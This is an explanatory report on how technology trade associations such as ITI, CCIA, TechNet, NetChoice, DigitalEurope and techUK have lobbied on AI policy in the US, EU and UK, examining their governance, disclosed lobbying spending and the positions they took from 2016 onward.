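# How technology trade associations have shaped AI policy in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom since 2016

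## What is a technology trade association, and which ones work on AI?

A trade association represents an industry to government and gets most of its money from its member companies. One technology association, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) in Washington, dates from 1916, as its executive Miller (2025) noted in written testimony to Congress, and its first members made office machines. Since about 2016, technology associations have consistently taken part in government debates in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom over whether and how to regulate AI. They answer consultations, meet ministers and legislators, propose amendments, publish studies and, in the United States, sue states. The EU adopted a general AI Act in 2024. The US Congress has passed no comparable statute, so the states have legislated instead, and Britain has left the matter largely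 to its existing regulators.

Lobbying means trying to influence a law, rule or official decision by approaching the people who make it. Agenda-setting happens earlier and influences which problems and remedies lawmakers consider at all. Preemption is the power of a US federal law to displace state laws on the same subject.

### Members, dues, board and staff

Companies pay annual dues to join an association, and large companies usually pay more than small ones. *Who Governs the Business Association?* (Egerod, Libgober and Thieme, 2026) gathers figures for American business associations in all industries. Of the roughly 1,000 with comparable dues, 87% charged on a scale. The median association's top rate was a little under four times its bottom rate. A few had far steeper scales, and richer associations tended to have steeper ones. Technology associations seldom publish their dues. Ubergizmo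 (2021) relayed a claim that Microsoft had paid as much as $1 million a year to the Internet Association, a Washington group that has since closed, but the claim rests on one unnamed source of the news site Ars Technica.

The members normally elect a board, which sets priorities and hires the chief executive. Voting rights are usually more equal than dues. Egerod and colleagues asked the US tax authority for the governing documents of a random sample of 328 associations and received 112 sets. In about three-quarters of these, every full member has one vote. A tenth give more votes to members with more money or a larger stake, and 6% give no vote to members outside the board. The missing documents are probably not a random subset, so these shares show the range of arrangements but only roughly how common each one is. Equal votes do not make boards representative, however. Among listed companies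 in the same industry, those with a seat on an association's board had more than eight times the assets of those without, and were 25 percentage points more likely to lobby in their own name.

A permanent staff, often a small one, does the day-to-day work. NetChoice has sued states from Maine to Texas, but its *About Us* page lists only about a dozen staff. TechNet's *Our Story* lists ten offices for that American association, seven of them in state capitals. Executives tend to stay longer than board members. Most of the associations that Egerod and colleagues followed lost a majority of their board members within four years, while about half had a chief executive who stayed for at least six. This gives staff some influence over an association's direction, but Egerod and colleagues doubt that they often take control, because a dissatisfied company can leave.

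### How rivals agree on a position

The members of a technology association compete with one another and often want different things from the same bill. techUK (2026), the main British body, manages these differences through layers of committees. It has 24 programmes, one of them on AI and data analytics. A council of members steers each programme, and working groups of members report to the council. Most associations draft papers in much the same way. Staff write a paper, the members' policy people send comments, and staff revise until the objections stop.

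Suppose an association's members include a company that develops large AI models and another that builds a recruitment tool on top of them. A bill would make someone responsible when the tool discriminates. Each company wants the duty to fall on the other, and neither will let the association argue the other's case. But both would readily sign a letter asking for a narrower duty and a later start date. The association could vote on who should bear the duty, but the losing members might resign and stop paying dues. So a member who feels strongly about one sentence can usually block it, while members who mildly like the sentence have little reason to fight for it. The association is left with the position that the fewest members oppose, which may not be one that many of them strongly want. That position tends to be defensive, because members agree more easily on opposing costs than on a proposal,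 and vague where the members differ.

Political scientists have long treated near-unanimity as the normal rule in trade associations, following a 1963 study by Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Dexter. Egerod and colleagues think the field has paid too little attention to the exceptions. In December 2017, for example, the board of the Financial Services Roundtable, a US finance group, changed its bylaws and forced out 37 member companies, including its incoming chairman's. It also matters who objects, because an association can survive losing a start-up more easily than losing the member that pays it the most.

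The Internet Association is the clearest example in technology of a trade association that collapsed when its members disagreed. It called itself the unified voice of the internet economy, and Bloomberg Law's *Tech Loses Once-Powerful Lobbying Group Amid Industry Divisions* (2021) noted that its members ranged from Amazon and Google to the home-cleaning service Handy. According to Axios' *Internet Association, once a top tech lobby, to fold* (2021), it had historically avoided competition policy, an area in which its largest members were under investigation. Its members then disagreed over its signature issue, Section 230, the US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Microsoft and Uber left in late 2021, the association's finances failed, and its board voted to dissolve it that December. Some smaller companies have since organised without the largest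 firms. Axios' *Not Big Tech steps up in Washington* (2024) reported that Internet Works, a coalition of 18 firms such as Reddit, Etsy and Pinterest, had become a formal association, mostly to defend Section 230.

### Why a company lobbies through an association as well as for itself

One reason companies join is to save money. The Computer and Communications Industry Association's (CCIA) *State Legislation* page notes that virtually every US state had an AI bill in its 2025 session. Few start-ups could follow all of those bills alone. TechNet's *Benefits of Membership* page offers them lobbying teams that track bills and share intelligence about others' positions. But Microsoft and Google have dozens of their own lobbyists, so saving money can hardly be why they keep paying for membership.

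For large companies, the cover an association provides is probably worth more. Toenshoff (2026), in *Collective irresponsibility*, argues that a company with an unpopular view prefers to let its association express it, because the public cannot easily tell which member was behind the position and cannot boycott a whole industry. In 2020, for example, Volkswagen made no public statement against stricter EU exhaust rules and worked through the European and German carmakers' associations. Toenshoff compared the scores that InfluenceMap, a campaign group, gives to the climate lobbying of companies and of their associations. Where both had taken a position on the same topic, companies that sell to consumers took a greener line than their associations in 72% of cases, against 63% for other companies. Companies that sell to consumers also stayed silent in about a third of cases when the association's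 line was strongly hostile to climate policy, but in only about 4% when it was strongly friendly. In a survey experiment in Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands, people said they would be less willing to buy from a company that had lobbied against climate measures, but they reacted much less when an industry association had done so.

The scores cannot establish motive, and all of this evidence concerns climate. Extending it to AI companies is an inference, but a reasonable one, since many sell directly to the public and their customers can switch to a rival in minutes.

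An association also lets a large company speak in the name of small ones. techUK has over 1,100 members, more than 700 of them small or medium-sized firms, and a minister may well listen harder to it than to one multinational. But its claim to speak for small firms is weaker than those numbers suggest because, as Toenshoff assumes, an association's position is roughly an average of its members' views, weighted by the effort each puts into shaping it, and a firm of thirty people with no policy staff puts in very little.

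### The main bodies

ITI covers the widest range of the AI supply chain. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, told the Senate Banking Committee that ITI's members include chipmakers, cloud providers and frontier AI labs (companies that develop the most capable general models). He argued that a rule for one layer of the industry affects the others, as one would expect from a body with members in every layer. BSA The Software Alliance, which now calls itself the Business Software Alliance, has a narrower base of companies that sell software to other businesses. It has asked Congress for a "precision" approach to preemption, according to MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'*.

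The other associations differ in approach as well as membership. TechNet's *Our Founders* page traces the group to Silicon Valley executives who wanted a link to policymakers in 1997, and its *Linda Moore* page puts its membership at nearly 100 companies. NetChoice, which prefers litigation, launched in 2001, according to Pluribus News' *The tech group challenging state efforts to protect kids online*, and had 37 members, according to its *2021 In Review* (2022). Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) reported that a former Google policy chief started Chamber of Progress as a centre-left group. Unusually, the companies that fund it can neither vote on its positions nor veto them, according to Chamber of Progress (2026). In Brussels, the broadest body is DigitalEurope, whose members include both companies and national associations.

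| Body | Founded | Size and type of member | AI focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| ITI | 1916 | 80 companies, from chips to applications, by Flynn's count | Export controls, standards, federal testing of models |
| BSA | 1988 | Business software firms; active in over 20 markets | Rules for business uses of AI; preemption |
| CCIA | 1972 | Communications and technology firms with over 1.6 million workers | State AI bills, copyright |
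| TechNet | 1997 | Nearly 100 companies, start-ups to giants | Congress and state capitals |
| NetChoice | 2001 | 37 online businesses in 2021 | State regulation, data centre taxes |
| Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) | 1999 | Several hundred software, data and publishing firms | AI in education, data and copyright |
| Chamber of Progress | 2021 | Corporate partners without a vote | Making the case for AI to the centre-left |
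| US Chamber of Commerce | 1912 | Businesses of every sector and size | AI as one business issue among many |
| **EU and UK** | | | |
| DigitalEurope | 1999 | 137 companies and 45 national associations | Simpler AI Act duties for industry |
| DOT Europe | 2000 | Online platforms | EU rules for platforms and AI |
| CCIA Europe | Arm of CCIA | Technology firms active in Europe | AI Act and other EU digital law |
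| techUK | 2013 | Over 1,100 firms, about two-thirds of them small or medium-sized | Adoption and regulation in Britain |
| **AI-specific** | | | |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | A handful of frontier developers | Safety research, shared practices |
| AI Alliance | 2023 | Over 50 companies, universities and research bodies at launch | Open models and tools |
| Data Center Coalition | Active by 2025 | Cloud firms, AI labs, data centre operators | Data centre and energy policy |
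| AI Infrastructure Coalition | November 2025 | Technology, energy and investment firms | Data centre construction, rivalry with China |

Some AI-specific bodies fit the definition of a trade association better than others. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, but it works more on technical safety than on bills, and the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, has universities among its members. The AI Infrastructure Coalition and the Data Center Coalition are trade associations in the ordinary sense, and their memberships overlap heavily. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, lists Meta, Microsoft and Google in the AI Infrastructure Coalition alongside ExxonMobil, the utility Duke Energy and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former congressman Garret Graves co-chair the coalition.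 Large companies commonly belong to several of the bodies in the table. The US Chamber is not a technology body, but it had more lobbyists working on AI in 2025 than any other organisation in Tanglis and O'Grady's count.

Several other kinds of organisation can be mistaken for trade associations. The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, includes universities, media organisations and rights groups as well as companies. It writes guidance and does not speak for the industry. Think tanks publish research in their own name and do not answer to member companies, although many accept corporate money. One of them, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is easily confused with ITI. A super PAC is a US campaign fund that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate its spending with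 candidates. One example is Leading the Future, which started in 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz. It tries to influence who is elected, while a trade association tries to persuade the people in office.

### Whom does DigitalEurope represent?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that tracks lobbying, has repeatedly described DigitalEurope as a voice of Big Tech, the largest and mostly American platform companies. DigitalEurope (2026) replied in February that this was incorrect because large technology companies were a small part of its membership, which spanned fields such as manufacturing, healthcare, energy and software. It said that its 43 national associations and 120 companies together represented more than 56,000 businesses, that each member had one vote, and that all corporate members paid the same fee. Its website gives slightly higher figures of 45 national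 associations and 137 companies.

The flat fee counts in DigitalEurope's favour. It is unusual by American standards, and it means no company can threaten to withdraw an outsized share of the corporate dues. The figure of 56,000 businesses is less persuasive. DigitalEurope has only 137 corporate members, so nearly all of those businesses must belong through a national association and have no vote of their own in Brussels. If the one-vote rule covers both corporate members and national associations, the corporate members hold about three-quarters of the votes. On its website, DigitalEurope describes them to prospective partners as among the world's largest companies in IT, telecoms and consumer electronics.

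That does not prove the campaigners right. A European telecoms group or machine-maker can be very large and still want something different from what Google wants. Positions take shape in the working groups and the comments members send in, and a count of members does not show who takes part. Comparing DigitalEurope's papers with what its members asked for separately would be a better test than either side's description of the membership.

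## What do public records reveal about their money, and what do they leave out?

Public records show some of the money behind trade associations, but seldom how their working groups settle on positions. Lobbyists in Washington must report each quarter what they earn or spend and on which subjects. In Brussels they declare an annual budget, while Britain's register of lobbyists contains no sums. None of these systems has a separate entry for AI, so every published figure for "AI lobbying" is an estimate. The estimates differ mainly because they count different things.

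### What American lobbyists must report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) covers attempts to influence Congress and the federal executive branch. A lobbying firm reports its income from each client, while a company or association with lobbyists on its own staff reports its expenses. Reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends. Each report gives a single total, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists general issue codes, a few lines of free text on bills and subjects, the lobbyists' names, and the chambers and agencies they approached.

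The Act counts people as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. An association president who meets two senators and spends the rest of the quarter running the association need not be listed. The Act's definition of lobbying also excludes lawsuits, advertising aimed at the public and some dealings with regulators. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of electricity policy, where data centre companies increasingly work through the stakeholder process at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. A consulting firm run by a former chairman of that commission represents the Data Center Coalition in the stakeholder process of PJM, which runs the wholesale power market for all or part of 13 states and Washington. None of this work appears in lobbying data.

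Adding reports together can also count the same money twice, because a client's own total should already include what it paid to outside firms. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a public database of the filings, deals with this by counting only the larger of the client's total and the outside firms' total for each organisation and year. On that basis, federal lobbying spending on all subjects was $5.33 billion in 2025, up 16% from 2024. But clients do not always include outside fees in their totals. LegiList's *Information Tech platform offering professional development and education opportunities*, its entry for LinkedIn, shows about $220,000 from the company itself for the third quarter of 2026 and $50,000 from the firm TwinLogic Strategies. The correct total is about $220,000 if LinkedIn included the fee and about $270,000 if it did not, and it is impossible to tell which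 from the filings.

Even two associations that did identical work could report different totals, because the form offers three accounting methods. One uses the Act's own definition of lobbying, and the other two use definitions in tax law, which also cover state legislation and appeals to the public.

State lobbying is disclosed through fifty separate state systems, whose rules vary widely. State Disclosure Platform's *Computer & Communications Industry Assn (CCIA)*, a third-party compilation, shows one registered lobbyist for CCIA in Minnesota in 2026 and no spending. CCIA may have spent nothing there, or the platform may simply have no data. This gap is especially serious for AI policy because the states have passed most American AI laws and several associations concentrate on the states. Super PACs and ordinary political committees, such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association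 PAC (2026), report campaign money separately to the Federal Election Commission.

### A NetChoice report, line by line

In July 2026 the lobbying firm S-3 Group (2026) filed a report showing $60,000 of income from its work for NetChoice between April and June. The line for expenses is blank because S-3 is a hired firm, not an organisation lobbying for itself.

Three blocks of activity follow. The first is coded for labour, antitrust and workplace issues and lists one bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which concerns competition among large platforms. The second is coded for telecommunications and covers the regulation of technology, "including" antitrust, Section 230, children's privacy, the App Store Accountability Act and, last, artificial intelligence. The third, under consumer issues, again covers children's privacy and app stores. Every block lists the same four lobbyists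 and their former government jobs. One directed floor operations for the House majority whip, and another was chief of staff to Senator Susan Collins. Each block ends with the bodies they approached, the House and the Senate.

AI takes up two words in a report covering $60,000 of lobbying. If S-3 had divided its effort equally among the three blocks, and then equally among the five subjects in the second, the AI share would be $4,000. That is only a guess, because the lobbyists might have spent most of the quarter on AI, or raised it once at the end of a meeting about app stores. Counting the full $60,000 as AI spending could easily overstate the true amount by a factor of fifteen. The report also names no AI bill. It doesn't give NetChoice's view of one either, because the form has no field for the client's position.

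*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by the American political reform group Issue One, reports that NetChoice spent the same sum on all its federal lobbying for the quarter. NetChoice's staff of about a dozen and its series of lawsuits must cost far more than $20,000 a month. The LDA total is therefore a poor guide to the size of an association that mostly litigates.

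The larger associations file longer reports, in which AI lobbying is even harder to separate from other work. ITI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists nine lobbyists and 14 issue codes. AI comes up under six of the codes: education, trade, energy, consumer issues, government operations and science. The other eight include tax, skilled immigration, broadband and commercial space. It is also unclear whether some entries count as AI lobbying. Under trade, for example, ITI lists the Chip Security Act, a bill about where advanced chips end up. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss a report that named only that bill, though the bill matters more to AI developers than many with AI in the title.

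CCIA's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the same quarter lists seven codes and two lobbyists. It names "AI Preemption" and "AI Voluntary Commitments" in one long block alongside spectrum, commercial space and South Korean platform rules. It still includes the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill that lapsed when the 2021–22 Congress ended, so some of the text has probably not been updated since. The subject lines are better evidence of an association's general interests than of what it did in a given quarter.

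### What tax returns add

Most American trade associations are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code and must make public an annual return, Form 990. It lists total revenue and spending, the pay of the top executives, the largest outside contractors and grants of more than $5,000 to other US organisations. Readers can usually work out the income from dues as well. The grants are worth checking because an association that funds a think tank or another campaign group need not mention it in a lobbying report. But the public return does not show which members paid or how much each gave. The information can also be old, since an association with the usual extension can file its return for 2025 as late as November 2026.

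Members occasionally publish some of the missing information. Companies cannot deduct the part of their dues that an association spends on lobbying, so the association normally tells them what share that is. Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* lists dues of $250,000 to ITI, of which Accenture counted 18%, or $43,750, as lobbying. For the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, the dues were $350,000 and the share 24%. The percentages are more informative than the dues, which show only what one large member paid, because associations generally give all their members the same percentage. If ITI did so, more than four-fifths of its dues income went to work that tax law does not treat as lobbying, which can include following bills, running committees and working on technical standards. An association's lobbying total may therefore leave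 out much of the work that gives it influence.

### The EU Transparency Register

The EU's Transparency Register is a public database of organisations that try to influence EU institutions. Under a 2021 agreement, organisations must register before certain activities, such as meeting a European commissioner, but no general law requires them to sign up. Companies and trade associations report their annual lobbying costs as a range, along with the number of staff involved, the legislation they track and the associations they belong to. The Commission separately publishes the meetings that commissioners and senior officials hold with lobbyists, a fuller disclosure than the US government provides.

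The budgets are the organisations' own estimates. The register's small secretariat can query an entry or remove an organisation, but it does not audit everyone's accounts. As in the United States, budgets are not broken down by subject. DigitalEurope lists the AI Act beside many other files, and its one budget covers them all. Industry's spending is also hard to compare with that of its critics, because organisations that do not represent commercial interests declare their total budget and main funders instead of their lobbying costs. A consumer group's figure therefore includes work unrelated to lobbying.

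Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl added up the digital industry's declared lobbying budgets and found €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. The total rose 16% in the first two years and 34% in the next two, while the AI Act went from proposal to law and then to an argument over its delay. The acceleration may not be due to AI, because the totals also cover lobbying on telecoms, chips, data protection, competition and the rules for online platforms. The sum could also have risen without any new lobbying, if companies registered for the first time or corrected declarations that had been too low. But growth of more than half in four years is too large to dismiss as a change in reporting, and it fits the American trend.

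### Britain's register and ministers' diaries

The United Kingdom publishes the least about money. A 2014 law set up a register of consultant lobbyists, who are paid to contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of someone else. Consultants must list their clients every quarter, but not their fees or the subjects they lobby on. In-house lobbyists are exempt. Trade associations are also exempt in practice, because the law excludes bodies that generally represent a class of people and get most of their income from those people. A start-up that hires a consultant to write to the technology secretary about an AI bill should therefore appear in the register, but techUK's staff could send the same letter on behalf of 1,100 companies without needing an entry.

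UK government departments publish lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations, normally every three months. Each entry gives the date, the organisations and a purpose, which may be as vague as "to discuss AI". The lists help researchers count how often techUK or Google met a minister, and can show which companies attended the same meeting, but they do not record what anyone asked for. Meetings with political advisers or middle-ranking officials, who do most of the drafting, are usually not listed. No official British source supports an estimate of spending on AI lobbying, or even on technology lobbying, like those campaigners produce for Brussels and Washington. A trade association's accounts show its income but need not list its lobbying spending separately.

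### How many American lobbyists work on AI?

The most widely quoted count comes from Tanglis and O'Grady at Public Citizen, who searched the reports filed with the House of Representatives from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found 3,570 lobbyists in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, and about 90% of these had reports that mentioned AI itself. In 2022, before the arrival of ChatGPT, they found 1,332, or 11%. Over the same period, the number of clients rose from 304 to 1,024, and the number of lobbyists naming data centres rose from 68 to 406.

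The count includes anyone who reported AI work at least once in the year, and most of these people have other work too. By this method, the word at the end of S-3's second block would make all four of NetChoice's lobbyists AI lobbyists. The search would also miss a lobbyist who worked on data centres but wrote "energy infrastructure". The count is a more reliable measure of how widely AI lobbying has spread than of how much work goes into it. Some of the growth may also come from AI having become a natural thing to mention in a report on health care or tax software. But wording can hardly explain all of the growth when it is this large and the number of clients has more than tripled.

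Tanglis and O'Grady also counted hirings, in which a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. Hirings rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, when corporations and their trade associations accounted for 5,016 of them, or 82%. That is a share of hirings, not of people or money, and it does not mean that 82% of lobbying opposed regulation. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog group, noted in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that companies' positions vary and some favour more oversight.

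The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists in the published ranking, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and Intuit, the maker of tax and accounting software, with 51. ITI and Google had 45 each. Eight of the 31 clients listed were trade associations, but only ITI was a technology association. The others represented sectors such as electricity, retail, drugs and hospitals.

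Most of ITI's 45 lobbyists probably worked for outside firms, since ITI's own report for the spring of 2026 lists only nine people, though the two figures are from different years. Fierce Government Relations, for instance, has registered as a lobbying firm for ITI. An outside lobbyist who spends a few hours a month on ITI's affairs counts the same as a full-time employee.

### How much money is it?

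Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, estimates what lobbying firms earn from AI work. Its estimate for the first three quarters of 2025 was almost $92 million, according to a summary in Holland & Knight's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports a record $37.2 million for the fourth quarter, which brings the year to almost $130 million. Bloomberg Government puts the total since the start of 2023 at nearly $300 million.

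These fees are for hired firms only, so they leave out in-house staff such as the nine lobbyists in ITI's report. Because the filings do not split fees by subject, any such estimate must either count whole fees or divide them by a rule the estimator chooses. LegiList puts all firms' fees in 2025 at $2.81 billion, so Bloomberg's AI figure is under 5% of the total, while Public Citizen's AI lobbyists are 26% of all lobbyists. The two percentages cover somewhat different populations, but the gap between them suggests that AI is often one of several subjects on which a client is lobbying.

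Bloomberg's latest figure for lobbying firms' AI income does not fit well with its earlier ones. Mehlman Consulting (2026), a lobbying firm that reproduces the analysis, gives more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That would put the first quarter of 2025 at about $39 million, above the figure reported as a record at the end of that year. Bloomberg may have revised its data or changed its method. This income has clearly grown, but it would be unwise to treat all the published figures as a single series.

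Issue One's totals cover the whole federal lobbying budgets of a chosen set of organisations, without separating out AI. Issue One (2025) counted $36 million for eight technology companies in the first half of 2025, and the eight companies on its full-year list spent $71 million. Sludge (2026), a news site that covers money in politics, reported more than $105 million in 2025 for 11 companies. The difference in the length of the lists could explain the gap between the full-year totals without any disagreement about the filings. Issue One's list of eight omits Amazon and Apple, for example, which spent $4.6 million and $2.7 million in the last quarter of 2025 alone, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

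Issue One's total of $41.8 million for 2026 covers January to June, as given in the text, although the subheading wrongly gives April to June. The second-quarter figures on the page add up to about $21.5 million, and Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives $20 million for the first quarter. An earlier version, Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026), gave $41 million because TikTok's new American joint venture had missed the filing deadline.

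Issue One describes its list as 11 companies "along with their leading trade associations", but it names nine companies (counting ByteDance and the TikTok venture as one) and two associations, TechNet and NetChoice. Those two together spent $930,000 in six months, about 2% of the total. TechNet's first-quarter spending fell from $570,000 in 2025 to $370,000 in 2026, and NetChoice's fell from $110,000 to $60,000, while Anthropic's more than quadrupled. The list omits the US Chamber, ITI, BSA and CCIA, so the 2% covers only two of the smaller lobbying operations. Company totals can also include the part of association dues spent on lobbying, so adding members' and associations' totals can count some money twice.

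Lobbying filings for the third quarter of 2026 came out in October. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. Added to Issue One's figures for the earlier quarters, that brings Meta's total for the first nine months to about $19 million. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second and 61% more than a year before.

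POGO's percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for them total $4.4 million. One possible reason is that POGO added the fees reported by hired firms to the companies' own totals, which would count some of the money twice if the companies had already included those fees, as the rules require. Both groups still found an increase over 2025. Spending by the AI labs has grown steeply. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, against $3.1 million in the whole of 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) noted that both labs had barely been present in Washington a few years earlier.

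### Associations, companies, labs and civil society compared

The table shows each organisation's latest spending figure and Public Citizen's count of its lobbyists. The spending covers all subjects, while the count includes only lobbyists who named AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025. A dash means that these sources give no figure. Organisations outside the published ranking had at most 28 such lobbyists, the number for the last organisation listed.

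| Organisation | Federal lobbying on all subjects, latest quarter | Source of spending figure | Lobbyists naming AI issues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade associations** | | | |
| US Chamber of Commerce | – | – | 91 |
| ITI | – | – | 45 |
| TechNet | $440,000 (Q2 2026) | Issue One | 28 or fewer |
| NetChoice | $60,000 (Q2 2026) | S-3 Group | 28 or fewer |
| **Large technology companies** | | | |
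| Meta | $5.9 million (Q3 2026) | Gold | 55 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million (Q2 2026) | Issue One | 45 |
| Amazon | $4.6 million (Q4 2025) | Axios | 48 |
| Microsoft | About $3 million (Q2 2026) | Issue One | 63 |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million (Q2 2026) | Issue One | 28 |
| **AI labs** | | | |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million (Q2 2026) | Issue One | 28 or fewer |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million (Q2 2026) | Issue One | 28 or fewer |
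| **Civil society** | | | |
| All non-corporate clients together, including universities | – | – | 1,094 hirings |

The two columns rank the organisations differently. Microsoft spends about half as much as Meta but has more lobbyists who name AI, perhaps because it sells AI to many kinds of customer. The lobbyist count is also much lower than a company's total number of lobbyists. Issue One found that Meta paid for 86 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026 and Alphabet for 111. The six companies it followed most closely had 324 in total, up from the 307 that Fortune (2026) reported for the first quarter.

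The two technology associations at the bottom of the spending column matter more than their spending suggests, because their members also lobby. Meta spends as much in a week as TechNet does in a quarter. But when TechNet sends Congress a letter, lobbyists for its nearly 100 member companies can repeat its argument at their employers' expense, and their lobbying reports will not mention TechNet.

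The row for civil society is the weakest. Public Citizen's 1,094 hirings cover every client that is not a corporation or corporate trade group, including universities, which may well be lobbying for research grants and not for rules on AI. Consumer, rights, labour and safety groups, the usual meaning of civil society, must therefore account for less than the remaining 18%. Corporate interests hold all of the first 30 places in the ranking and 91 of the first 100. No comparable total exists for spending by civil society groups. Charities among them can also face tax limits on how much they lobby, so some of their work on AI takes the form of research and public campaigning, which an LDA report would not cover.

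## How did associations first frame AI policy, from 2016 to 2022?

Between 2016 and 2022, technology trade associations answered official consultations, issued principles and sat on an expert group in Brussels. Few legislators had a settled view of AI then, and few organisations were lobbying on it. The associations' own papers are a better guide to their positions than lobbying reports, which seldom record what lobbyists asked for.

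These papers repeatedly argue that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, rely on existing law, scale duties to risk, prefer voluntary standards, and avoid rules that differ between countries or states. Versions of all five arguments had appeared in official texts by the end of 2020. But others were usually making the same arguments, sometimes before the associations did.

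### The White House asks for advice, 2016

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public how the United States should prepare for AI. OSTP (2016) published the 161 responses that September. That total somewhat overstates the level of engagement, because several people answered two or three times and one response consisted only of the sentence "Use Clarke's three laws!"

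CCIA's answer, reprinted in OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is a clear early version of the industry case. CCIA argued that AI had uses in too many sectors for any single rule to suit them all. It said AI was not emerging in a "regulatory vacuum", because the most sensitive uses already fell under rules on privacy, finance, energy or transport, and each of those sectors had an expert agency. CCIA wanted the government to bring the agencies together before it considered new rules. Any rules still needed should be broad principles, with best practices agreed on by industry and other interested groups.

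CCIA reasoned the same way about discrimination, arguing that laws on housing, finance and employment already offered remedies, whatever tool had produced the unfair outcome. It also opposed requiring a human in every AI decision, because people are biased too. The argument for relying on existing law is weak on enforcement, because a rejected job applicant can hardly use discrimination law to challenge software if she does not know that software rejected her, and CCIA proposed no duty to tell her.

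Two other industry bodies took similar positions. The Application Developers Alliance, which had nearly 200 corporate members, thought current laws were sufficient and warned that early regulation would fall hardest on small firms. It cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had not yet taken effect, as a threat to credit card fraud detection and online recommendations. The Global Information Infrastructure Commission said AI could be governed through voluntary agreements, common standards, industry best practices or government authority, which it called "the last option". But it thought it reasonable to set "perhaps much higher standards" of safety for smart machines than for older technologies.

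Google, a longtime CCIA member, gave an answer very close to CCIA's. Both wanted expert agencies to lead on specific uses, and both favoured self-regulation and best practices. They even shared some wording, asking for the release of "robust datasets that enable responsible analysis and use" and praising "pro-innovation" copyright regimes. The overlap does not show who wrote the words first, but it is a rare public sign of a process that normally stays inside working groups. Unlike both, Microsoft suggested research on phased testing for safety-critical AI, similar to clinical trials, and hoped that better evidence would lead to "more meaningful regulations".

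Some groups outside industry also favoured regulatory restraint. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI, also advised against broad regulation, because experts were so uncertain about the technology's future. Others wanted more intervention in particular areas. Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the law professor Frank Pasquale wanted regulators to hold back automation that "controls, stigmatizes, and cheats innocent people".

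In October the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across the US government, published the White House's conclusions. It found a general consensus among the respondents against broad regulation of AI, and advised agencies to start from existing rules and adapt them where necessary, which was close to what CCIA had asked for. The NSTC did not recommend a federal robotics commission or an agency to regulate algorithms the way drugs are regulated, both of which scholars had already proposed and Mercatus had opposed.

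The match between CCIA's request and the White House report does not prove that CCIA influenced it. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI, a small research non-profit, called the same report very promising because it recommended investing in research on longer-term AI. If such a match were enough, MIRI could claim as much influence as CCIA.

### From answers to principles

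ITI released its *AI Policy Principles* on 24 October 2017. The five-page document covered the responsibilities of industry, the role of governments, and partnerships between them, according to 9to5Mac's *Council representing Apple & other tech companies says AI could add $13T*. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reported that ITI accepted its industry's obligation to minimise AI's risks, including harmful bias from data. In return, ITI asked governments to fund research, consider existing policy tools first and be cautious about new laws or taxes.

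Associations Now (2017) reported that the reception was mixed. Gizmodo questioned whether governments should "think twice" about AI laws when concerns about safety and social justice were mounting. The offer was also lopsided, since ITI's members could fall short of their promises without penalty, while a government that held off from legislating gave up its main means of enforcing them. Intel (2017), an ITI member, published its own paper, which was slightly more open to regulation and included identifying where regulators should intervene among the purposes of AI policy.

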